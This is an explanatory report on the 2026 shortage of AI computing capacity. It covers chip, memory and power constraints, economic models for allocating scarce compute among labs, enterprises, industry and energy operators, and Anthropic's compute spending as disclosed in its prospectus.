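# Who gets scarce computing power: AI labs, enterprises, traditional industries and energy operators

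## Computing capacity, its users and the shortage of 2026

Compute is the capacity of computers to carry out heavy calculation, especially the calculation that builds and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the kind of arithmetic AI uses, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centers and either use them or rent them out. In 2026 buyers have wanted more of this capacity than chipmakers, builders and power companies could deliver, so some of them wait, pay more or go without. A chip manufacturer in Taiwan, three memory makers, a handful of cloud companies and the AI labs each make part of the decision about who gets capacity, mostly in private contracts.

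Builders measure compute in megawatts of power, and renters measure it in chip-hours, meaning one accelerator for one hour. Customers of a finished model usually pay by the token, a small unit of text or code. Megawatts can be converted to chip-hours fairly well. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. That is a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, and 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Chip-hours don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate, because a large model needs more calculation per token than a small one and engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens from the same chip.

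### Training and inference

Training builds a model by repeatedly feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. The same accelerators can often do both, so a lab short of capacity has to choose between them, but training and inference have different requirements.

A large training run spreads one model across many thousands of chips that continually exchange results, so the chips must share a fast network and be available at the same time. The scale keeps rising. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt site as large but no longer big enough for training at the frontier. Because no customer is waiting for an answer, the site can be far from any city and the run can start a day late. Engineers save a copy of the model's state at intervals, so a run can recover from a failure, but it loses the work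 done since the last copy and the time needed to restart.

Inference can be divided into smaller pieces than training. One copy of a model needs anything from a single chip to a rack of them, and a provider can run many copies in many places, adding a few at a time. Delay matters much more than in training because a person or a program is waiting. It matters most for agents, models that carry out a task by themselves over many steps, because the delays add up. Demand also rises and falls with the working day, and an outage stops customers' work at once. Some inference can wait, such as summarizing an archive overnight. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, much of the calculation is inference.

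### From wafer to token

An accelerator starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer, a thin disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates that wafer production happens about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design the leading American AI chips, and all depend on TSMC's decisions about whose wafers to make.

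Those decisions are partly a matter of relationships. At a groundbreaking in Arizona on December 4, 2026, Hock Tan, head of the chip designer Broadcom, recalled asking TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, for more capacity as a good friend. Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too, and asked what would become of them, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*. TSMC also does not simply auction its output. Morales (2026), in *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*, reported that Wei had promised shareholders stable prices in June, despite the shortage. A seller that holds its price below what the market would bear has to choose among buyers in some other way, which economists call rationing.

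Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call TSMC a "kingmaker" and report that it gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. Accelerators are larger and need more complex packaging than phone chips, so they sell for more. AI has also driven most of TSMC's growth, and the big labs' commitments let it see demand several years ahead. Money still counts, but the size and length of an order seem to matter more than the bid for each wafer. The SemiAnalysis analysts estimate that moving 5% of the phone industry's 2026 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometer process to AI would yield about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, if memory and packaging were available.

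Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is bought separately and consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, using the same wafer capacity that yields the ordinary memory (DRAM) in phones, PCs and servers, so they must first decide how much of each to make. Chiam and colleagues calculate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as DRAM for the same amount of data, so each extra stack considerably reduces the supply of ordinary memory. All three firms acknowledge that they favor HBM, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

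Memory makers increasingly use long contracts to choose among customers. Many of Micron's recent agreements run for five years and include cash deposits and take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays whether or not it takes delivery. The first 26 agreements brought in $32 billion of deposits and other financial commitments, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. These terms suit buyers with large cash reserves and predictable needs.

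About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC packages the chips, mounting processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished accelerator then goes to its designer. Google and Amazon put most of theirs into their own data centers, while Nvidia and AMD sell to others and decide whose orders to fill first.

The chip still needs a building and a power supply. Developers, the local authorities that grant permits, and the utilities and grid operators that approve connections control both. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Delays late in a project are common. Creative Strategies' *Counting Real AI Capacity* describes how a campus can have its chips, transformers and substation in place but earn nothing because the cooling loop has not passed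 its first test or the only crew able to certify the racks is on another job.

Once the chips are running, whoever controls them decides how to divide their hours. A cloud company, which owns data centers and rents out capacity, can also keep some for its own products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant gets chips before the customers of Azure, its cloud business. A frontier lab, a developer of the most capable models, divides its hours again between research and paying users. Users are billed for chip time in tokens, so a small firm buying tokens depends on a series of earlier decisions in which it had no part.

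### Why an idle hour is lost

The owner of an accelerator can queue jobs and store results, but cannot save an idle hour at night for use during the day. Meanwhile, the chip ages, and newer chips reduce the value of its remaining hours. Providers therefore try to shift demand to times when they have spare capacity. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily doubled how much users could do in off-peak periods, as The Decoder reported in *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

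Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, or roughly $270,000 an hour, when it starts operating at full capacity. Opening a site late costs less than leaving its chips idle for the same period, because delay mostly postpones the earnings. Their model puts the cost of opening a year late at $543 million, which is far less than a year's revenue but more than the $441 million cost of paying double for electricity throughout the site's life. The model rests on public data and many contestable assumptions, and the team trusts its ranking more than any one figure. Because idle chips earn nothing, a reserved share, meaning capacity set aside for a named group, has a cost whenever the group leaves it unused, unless someone else may borrow it in the meantime.

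### Four groups of users

Four kinds of buyer compete for these hours: frontier labs, enterprises, traditional industries and energy operators. Enterprises are businesses and other large organizations that buy AI services or rent accelerators for their own work. Traditional industries are those whose main product is not digital, and energy operators produce, transmit or dispatch energy. The table gives the typical case for each.

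| Group | What it buys | How urgently | For how long | How it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Whole clusters for training, large fleets of chips for inference | Immediately, since rivals are expanding too | Years, with short rentals to fill gaps | Multi-year commitments, or chips and sites of their own |
| Enterprises | Tokens, AI software, some rented accelerators | Within seconds for live services, hours for background work | All year, with daily peaks | By token, subscription or chip-hour |
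| Traditional industries | Simulation runs, AI inside other products, small on-site systems | By a design deadline or season, instantly on a production line | Bursts of days or weeks; years for on-site equipment | Project budgets and equipment purchases |
| Energy operators | Forecasts, grid studies, control-room systems | By fixed operating deadlines | Small steady use, more in an emergency | Operating budgets, often under a regulator's eye |

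The groups overlap. A car maker counts as part of traditional industry when it simulates a crash and as an enterprise when its programmers use a coding assistant. Google is a frontier lab, a cloud company and a chip designer. A utility may rent accelerators in a data center that it also supplies with power. Any rule that grants access by type of user would have to define how to classify such buyers, who would have an incentive to claim whichever category gets better access.

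### How short supply is

The clearest sign of demand is traffic on OpenAI's API, which mostly business customers use to connect their own software to its models. Traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. These figures exclude the ChatGPT app, and tokens from different models take different amounts of calculation, so the need for chips may not have grown at the same rate. There were also signs that supply was short. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described spending a lot of time hunting for last-minute capacity and giving up projects for lack of it. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist accelerator-rental firm they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken. Rental prices rose, and some providers capped use.

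The main constraint on AI chip supply has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and HBM became the constraint. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, the processors themselves. They could still get more logic wafers then by outbidding phone and PC makers. That is now much harder because Nvidia's newest chips have joined Google's and Amazon's on the 3-nanometer process. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave few other customers to outbid.

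As of early December 2026, the tightest constraint appears to be memory, with advanced wafers close behind. Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and does not foresee when supply will match demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. Its supply will grow by a little over 20% in each of those two years. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, and that SK Hynix's chairman expects production to lag demand by 20% until at least 2030. At the Arizona ceremony, Wei joked to customers, "I don’t have any more wafers to share with you," but AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still asked for more when she spoke on stage.

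How scarce packaging is remains less clear. Chiam and colleagues saw the shortage easing in March, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, still listed packaging among TSMC's shortages in September. Packaging has more substitutes than the other two, since outside contractors and Intel can do some of the work.

Shortages of power and buildings limit computing capacity in particular places more than they limit the world total. In April the head of the cloud company Vultr said that all the power available through 2026 was already committed. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because capacity it was renting from other providers would arrive late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* linked that delay to wider problems with electricity and local opposition. ServerNews's *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* reported that TSMC has sent staff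 to check whether American data centers are really being built and have power. But in June Phillips-Robins and colleagues treated chips sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity as a future danger. If power were already the main limit everywhere, such stockpiles would be common.

New production capacity will ease the shortage only slowly. TSMC plans to open one new 3-nanometer plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028, and to more than double capacity on its newer 2-nanometer process in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Micron's next two sites should start up in mid-2027 and increase output gradually. The memory shortage also affects users outside AI, even if they never rent an accelerator. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* notes that industries relying on memory-intensive technology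 already face higher costs and less certain supply.

Most of these forecasts come from companies that profit from scarcity, so they call for some caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November that several chipmakers may be counting on the same few buyers, who can open only so many data centers, as Fakti reported in *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Announced projects are also a weak guide to what will be built. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counted more than 200 gigawatts of announced data centers worldwide but expected a little over 100 to be added in five years. Some experts quoted in the South Korean press foresee a glut of memory in 2029. None of this makes more chips available in 2027, because most of that year's memory already has a buyer.

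## How to compare rival claims on a scarce resource

While supply is this tight, more compute for one group of users means less for another. Economists compare such claims by marginal value, which is what a user gains from one more unit and can differ greatly from the average value per unit. A grid operator may depend completely on its evening forecast, but once the forecast has run, more chip-hours would add almost nothing. We therefore can't decide how much capacity the operator should have just from knowing that its forecast matters more than a chatbot.

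Suppose a lab's next unit would bring it 10 and an enterprise's last unit brings it 6. Moving one unit from the enterprise to the lab adds 4 to the total. As more units move, the lab turns to less useful work and its marginal value falls, while the enterprise keeps only its best uses and its marginal value rises. The gains run out when the two are equal. In symbols, user *i* gets xᵢ units out of a supply of X and draws a value Vᵢ(xᵢ) from them. The total, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), is greatest when

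MV₁(x₁) = MV₂(x₂) = … = MVₙ(xₙ) = p, with x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X,

where MVᵢ is user *i*'s marginal value and p is the level they all share. A user whose very first unit is worth less than p gets none.

A market can reach this division even if nobody knows all the users' values. Each buyer keeps buying until another unit is worth no more to it than the price. Since all buyers face the same price, they all stop at the same marginal value. If buyers together want exactly the X units on offer at that price, the market clears and total value is at its maximum. This assumes that what buyers will pay measures what the units are worth.

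### A market with 100 units

Take a supply of 100 units and four users. The table shows what each wants and what it gets in three cases.

| User | Units wanted | Value of each unit | Units at the market price | Units with a cap of 5 on the grid operator's bid | Best division with a spillover of 6 from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | 2 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Frontier lab | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
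| Enterprises | 30 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Traditional industry | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| **Total value** | | | **1,044** | **960** | **1,080** |

The grid operator and the lab outbid everyone else for 82 units. Enterprises want 30 but only 18 remain, so the price settles at 8, where they are indifferent between buying and going without. Industry will pay no more than 4 and gets nothing. Total value is 2 × 50 + 80 × 10 + 18 × 8 = 1,044, of which buyers pay the sellers 800 and keep 244. Each user here values all its units equally until it has enough, so the marginal values can't match exactly, and the rule becomes that nobody who goes without a unit values it more than anyone who has one.

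Equal sharing does much worse than the market. Max-min fairness gives every user the same amount and divides whatever some don't want among the others. The operator would get 2 units, industry 20, enterprises 30 and the lab 48, for a total value of 900. That is 144 less than under the market, because units worth 10 to the lab go to users who value them at 8 or 4.

The market's advantage depends on the bids, which can mislead for three reasons: limited budgets, spillovers and market power.

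### Limited budgets, and prices against rationing

Suppose a regulator lets the grid operator spend no more than 5 per unit. The operator would still gain 50 from each unit, but it now loses the auction, and its 2 units go to enterprises. Society loses 100 and gains 16, a net loss of 84. The regulator could avoid this cheaply by lifting the cap, since the operator would pay only the market price of 8 per unit. However, some projects are short of money because the people who looked at them thought they weren't worth it, so a small budget doesn't always mean that a valuable use is going unfunded.

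Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, worked out when limited budgets do enough damage to make equal rations better than prices. In the model a consumer demands

x = A − Bmp + e,

where p is the price, e is the consumer's need relative to the average, m is how much an extra dollar matters to that consumer, and A and B are constants. Poorer consumers have a higher m, so a given price deters them more. The ideal is an average share plus e, which is what each consumer would buy if all had the same income. An equal ration ignores e. Its error, measured as the average squared distance from the ideal, is therefore V(e), the variance of needs. A market price responds to needs but also to income, and its error is B²p²V(m). The advantage of the price system is the difference:

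V(e) − B²p²V(m).

Prices allocate a scarce resource better than rationing when needs vary widely, but worse when incomes vary widely. Income differences matter more as the market price rises, so a severe shortage strengthens the case for rationing.

Weitzman also expressed the result in measurable quantities, as twice the variance of demand among people with equal incomes, minus the variance of demand overall. Prices serve need better than equal rations if more than half of the variance in demand remains once budgets are equal. For example, if the chip-hours a university's departments would buy have a variance of 100, a price is better when departments with equal budgets still show a variance of 70, and equal rations are better when that figure is 30.

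It is unclear how far this applies to compute. The model assumes an official cannot tell users apart, so it fits a group of academic laboratories better than a choice between a grid operator and a frontier lab, which are easy to distinguish and have very different needs. Weitzman also limits the argument to goods whose fair distribution society treats as an end in itself, such as basic food, legal aid and medical care, whereas most compute is an input for making something else. The model holds supply fixed, which is a reasonable approximation in 2026 because new chip plants take years to build. It also leaves out who receives the money that buyers pay, although Weitzman warned that this might be the most relevant consideration.

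*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) takes into account that money matters more to some people than to others. Buyers and sellers in its model know privately how much they value the good and how much they value a dollar, and a planner who controls only this market tries to maximize everyone's total benefit. The ordinary market price is not always best. If one side of the market is poorer, the planner charges buyers more than sellers receive and pays the difference to the poorer side in equal lump sums. If inequality within one side is large, and people's behavior in the market reveals who is poor, price controls can be better even though they lead to rationing.

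For compute, it matters whether the inequality is among sellers or buyers. In a 2018 draft, Dworczak and colleagues pointed out that people willing to sell at a low price tend to need money, while people who choose to buy tend to need it less. A low price with a queue therefore mostly helps buyers who could have paid anyway. The draft found no case for rationing buyers as long as the planner could make lump-sum payments, though there could be one if it couldn't. In the 100-unit market, a price ceiling of 4 would bring industry in, but it would also give the lab, which needs no help, the same discount as everyone else. The four users would then want 132 units, and if sellers handed out the 100 at random, total value would fall to about 924.

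Economists have an older objection to interfering with prices for the sake of fairness. Under the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, the benchmark used in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025), an income tax can do all worthwhile redistribution if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a technical condition. Organizations don't fit the theorem neatly, but for a poorly funded hospital or university, the nearest equivalent to redistribution through income tax is a grant that it can spend on compute or on something else.

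### Spillovers and questions of public value

A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose each unit that industry uses also brings benefits worth 6 to others, perhaps because a safer design protects people who never buy the product. Each unit is then worth 10 to society, although industry still bids 4. Moving the enterprises' 18 units to industry adds 2 per unit, or 36 in all. A subsidy of 6 per unit would let industry bid up to 10 and win those units. It would cost the public 108, and since the price would rise to 10, sellers would take in 1,000 instead of 800. Reserving 18 units for industry would produce the same division without the subsidy, but an official would have to decide who qualifies and would sometimes get it wrong.

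The size of the spillover matters as much as its existence, because the market's division is still the best one if the spillover is below 4 per unit. An official who moves 18 units in the belief that the spillover is 6, when it is really 3, expects a gain of 36 but causes a loss of 18. If industry valued its own use at 11, it would outbid the lab without help, and the spillover would make no difference. The same questions apply to safety research at AI labs, since much of its benefit would go to people outside the lab.

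Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, make a broad version of the spillover argument. For example, asking how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics has enormous social value but earns the person asking nothing, while asking how to get more people to click on advertisements earns money at once and does society little good. A market will therefore produce too many answers to the second kind of question. They add the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that nobody can judge what an answer is worth before having it, so buyers will favor routine work with known returns over research that might yield a great deal or nothing. They conclude that no single form of regulation suits the whole industry, and propose utility-style regulation for chips, competition and disclosure rules for tokens, and some public allocation for questions whose social value far exceeds their private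 value.

Litowitz and colleagues' own arithmetic weakens their argument as it applies to ordinary questions. They divide the highest projection of American AI electricity use in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours, by 0.0005 watt-hours per token, and get about 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. If a short question and its answer take 100 tokens, that is about 2,200 questions per person per day. They put the price of one more token at fractions of a cent, so a scientist can ask about antibiotic resistance at trivial cost, however many advertisers are asking about clicks. They themselves argue that well-posed questions will be scarcer than tokens.

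The argument is stronger for large jobs. An agent that used 10 million tokens on one research problem would use 44 days of one person's share, and training a specialized scientific model can take far more. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes that all AI electricity goes to inference, while the paper puts training's share at 30–40%. It is also a projection for 2028, so it doesn't help people who need chips in 2026.

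Even for large jobs, valuable research can still get compute in a market if a public funder pays for it. The scientist then needs no revenue from the answer, and governments already fund basic research for this reason, as Litowitz and colleagues note. A grant can buy chip-hours just as it buys microscopes. Funders may spend too little on compute compared with salaries or equipment, but *Photons = Tokens* has no data on that, or on what people use tokens for. Comparing antibiotic resistance with click-through rates sets one of the best uses of public money against one of the least appealing uses of private money. A better comparison would be between the benefits of one more unit of compute in each use.

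Grants work only if there is computing power to buy, which is a serious weakness in the present shortage. When TSMC picks its customers and the rental firms are full, a researcher with money may still get nothing. That is a better reason to reserve some capacity than the general claim that markets neglect public goods.

### Market power

A seller with no competitors may earn more by selling less. In the 100-unit market, a single owner of all the capacity earns 800 by charging 8 per unit. If it charges 10, it sells only 82 units but earns 820. The other 18 units sit idle, and enterprises lose uses worth 144. A competitor with spare units would undercut that price. The rental market was full in early 2026, so idle chips were not the obvious problem. But a dominant supplier could also gain by expanding slowly or by favoring customers who don't compete with it.

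Litowitz and colleagues report that the leading GPU vendor had gross margins near 75% in 2024, which they attribute largely to production bottlenecks and extreme demand. High margins alone don't prove that a seller is holding back supply, because when supply is fixed, the price can rise far above cost even with many competing sellers. Litowitz and colleagues also argue that a few companies effectively decide who may use the best models, through price tiers, usage limits and terms of service.

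Buyers can have market power too. Suppose 3 of the 10 that the lab bids for each unit comes from keeping capacity away from its rivals. The lab gains that 3 at someone else's expense, so each unit is worth only 7 to society. The market still gives the lab its 80 units, even though enterprises wanted 12 more units at 8. Society loses 1 on each of those 12 units, or 12 in total. Someone who sees only the bids can't distinguish this lab from one with better uses for the chips.

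### Letting users choose their own priority

Even where bids measure value well, supply and demand change from hour to hour. A spot price that changes with them would keep directing capacity to the most valuable uses, but spot markets can be expensive to organize and many customers dislike unpredictable bills. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) instead proposes a menu of contracts, each with a price and a probability of service. Customers choose a contract in advance, and when supply falls short, the seller serves them in order of the priority they bought. The theory developed mainly around electricity, but according to *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (Wilson, 1989), rationing by priority is common in capital-intensive industries whose output cannot be stored, a description that fits data centers well.

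Gérard and Papavasiliou (2021), in *The role of service charges in the application of priority service pricing*, set out the customer's choice. A customer who values service at v picks the contract with the largest

r(v − s) − p,

where r is the probability of service, s is a charge for actual use and p is a fee due in any case. People who value service more choose higher reliability, so the choice reveals how urgent their need is without anyone having to ask.

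Suppose all 100 units are available nine days in ten, and an outage leaves 82 on the tenth. The spot price would be 8 on ordinary days and could be 9 on short ones. The seller offers guaranteed service for 8.10 a day and interruptible service, which stops on short days, for 7.20 a day, with no further charge for use. Each fee equals the average a customer would pay for the same service at spot prices. The lab gains 10 − 8.10 = 1.90 from guaranteed service and 0.9 × 10 − 7.20 = 1.80 from interruptible service, so it chooses guaranteed service. The grid operator does too. Enterprises would lose 0.10 on guaranteed service and break even on interruptible service. Industry buys neither. On a short day, the whole cut therefore falls on the enterprises' 18 units, and the remaining 82 produce 900. If the cut fell at random across all 100 units, the remaining 82 would produce about 856 on average.

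A seller needs only a few service classes. The value lost by offering only *n* classes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n², and Gérard and Papavasiliou report that three classes capture nearly 90% of the possible benefit. Chao and Wilson also showed that customers' choices among classes indicate what extra capacity would be worth. For compute, an interruptible class would suit jobs that can resume from saved progress, such as some training runs and overnight document processing.

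Customers do as well under priority service as under spot prices only if they care about average outcomes and not about risk. Wilson's results also depend on stable preferences, and a lab whose needs change with each new model might regret a contract it signed a year earlier. Priority service leaves every customer at least as well off as under random rationing only if the seller refunds its excess revenue equally, which a private cloud company has no reason to do. Limited budgets also remain a problem, since a grid operator that may spend no more than 5 can afford neither class. Knowledge Problem's *Network Reliability as a Differentiated Product* suggests a partial remedy for electricity, which is to give everyone a basic level of reliability and charge extra only for more.

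### Sharing chips, memory and storage

Inside a company or a university, teams often share a cluster without paying for it, and their jobs need different mixes of processors, memory and storage. Giving every team an equal share of each resource leaves one with unused memory and another with unused processors. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues extended max-min fairness to this case. A team's dominant resource is the one for which its needs take up the largest fraction of the cluster's total. The rule gives each team the same share of its dominant resource and makes that share as large as the cluster allows.

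Their example has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each task of team A needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so its dominant resource is memory. Each task of team B needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so its dominant resource is processors. The rule lets A run 3 tasks and B run 2. A then has 12 gigabytes and B has 6 processors, which is two-thirds of the total in each case. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give the general formula for the common share:

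x = 1 / maxᵣ (d₁ᵣ + d₂ᵣ + … + dₙᵣ).

Here dᵢᵣ is the fraction of resource *r* that team *i* needs, divided by the fraction it needs of its dominant resource. A third team, C, joins and mainly needs storage, which A and B don't use. For every 6% of the storage, C needs 3% of the processors and 1% of the memory. The three teams' dᵢᵣ values for processors add up to ½ + 1 + ½ = 2, the largest sum for any resource, so each team gets half of the resource it needs most, compared with a third under an equal split.

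Under the rule, a team also gains nothing by exaggerating its needs. In slides for their talk, Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, and some users ran pointless loops to raise their usage figures. A market in which A and B start with equal budgets would use more of the cluster than the rule does, but B could raise its share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) reports that Kueue, a job-queueing system for shared clusters, now bases its fair sharing on dominant resource fairness.

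These guarantees can greatly reduce output. Parkes and colleagues showed that with *m* types of resource, the rule may deliver only about 1/m of the greatest possible total benefit. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, looked for a better rule, measuring loss against the best division that is itself fair. With two resources, they found a rule whose loss is close to zero when there are many users. With three or more, such as chips, memory and storage, they proved that no rule can improve on the 1/m guarantee if it gives every user at least the benefit of an equal split and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. These are worst-case results, and the loss with an ordinary mix of jobs may be much smaller.

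The rule is harder to apply to training because it assumes that half the resources will do half the work. A run that needs 1,000 chips at once may get nothing useful from 500, and Parkes and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when tasks can't be divided. Equal shares can also produce unequal progress when a cluster contains several generations of chips. *eFAIR* (2026) describes two alternatives for such clusters. Themis compares how long jobs take to finish, and Gavel compares how much work each job completes on the chips it receives.

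Dominant resource fairness allocates resources without considering what the work is worth. All users have equal claims unless the cluster's owner gives some of them more weight. Under equal sharing, a grid operator would get its 2 units in the 100-unit market for free, since they fall well within an equal share, but a frontier lab would get only 48 of the 80 units it wants.

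## Frontier labs: research, customers and safety work

Frontier labs want far more compute than other users do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained why in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, before listing its shares, and amended in November. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company as saying it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to build and run its models.

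More compute lets a lab train a larger model, or train the same one for longer, and customers can quickly switch to whichever model works best. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker relative to rival models. Business use may also dip in summer, so one quarter is weak evidence that model quality caused the slowdown.

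Compute also speeds up research, because with more chips researchers can test more ideas at once on small models before they commit to a large run. AI models now do some of this work, which requires compute for inference as well as for the experiments. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added in the first amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A lab that expects this will want chips early, because faster research this year also improves the tools it will use next year.

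Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent capacity to Anthropic but also compete with it, and could put their own needs first. If Anthropic waits to secure capacity, one of them or OpenAI may take it, so Anthropic may bid more partly to keep chips from competitors.

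Rivalry also makes it hard for one lab to cut back on compute. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that most of this slowdown has to happen across the industry. A lab that bought less compute could fall behind unless its rivals did the same.

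These motives make a lab's demand large, and construction times make it long-term. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Higher prices also do little to reduce demand, at least for a few months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic needed more capacity than it had booked and spent $5.0 billion, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill, on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It still expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

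A lab can't replace missing chips with staff or other machines within a quarter, and it may permanently lose customers it turns away. Anthropic could also afford to pay. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its November listing was due to bring in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

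Compute prices still affect a lab's profits. If all of Anthropic's compute had cost 20% more in the third quarter, the extra $2.0 billion would have wiped out most of its $2.5 billion adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges. Given more time, a lab can also respond to high prices by designing models that need less compute per task.

### What a dollar of compute brings in

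Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of it went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the figures above them.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
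|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.84 |

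Anthropic's quarterly revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This was partly because the company had ordered its capacity a year or more earlier, so when demand jumped, revenue grew faster than the compute bill. The ratio fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought a large amount of extra capacity at short notice.

Each dollar of serving cost brought in about $6.80 of revenue (16.29/2.38). This is an average for serving customers, and the value of one more dollar of research compute could be far above or below it. Customers pay for a model that took years of research to build, so some of the $6.80 is a return on that research. The results of current research will come later and unevenly, with many experiments leading nowhere and a few improving every later model. A half-year's accounts record the cost of all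 these experiments but not their later results.

An extra dollar spent on compute can also bring in much less revenue than the average dollar. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.24 of extra revenue, compared with the second-quarter average of $2.08. This is only a rough measure of marginal value, because some of the extra compute probably went to research, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million over the same period.

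Anthropic's own choices are a better guide to how much it values research compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the company seems to sell less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. This suggests that Anthropic values the last unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers.

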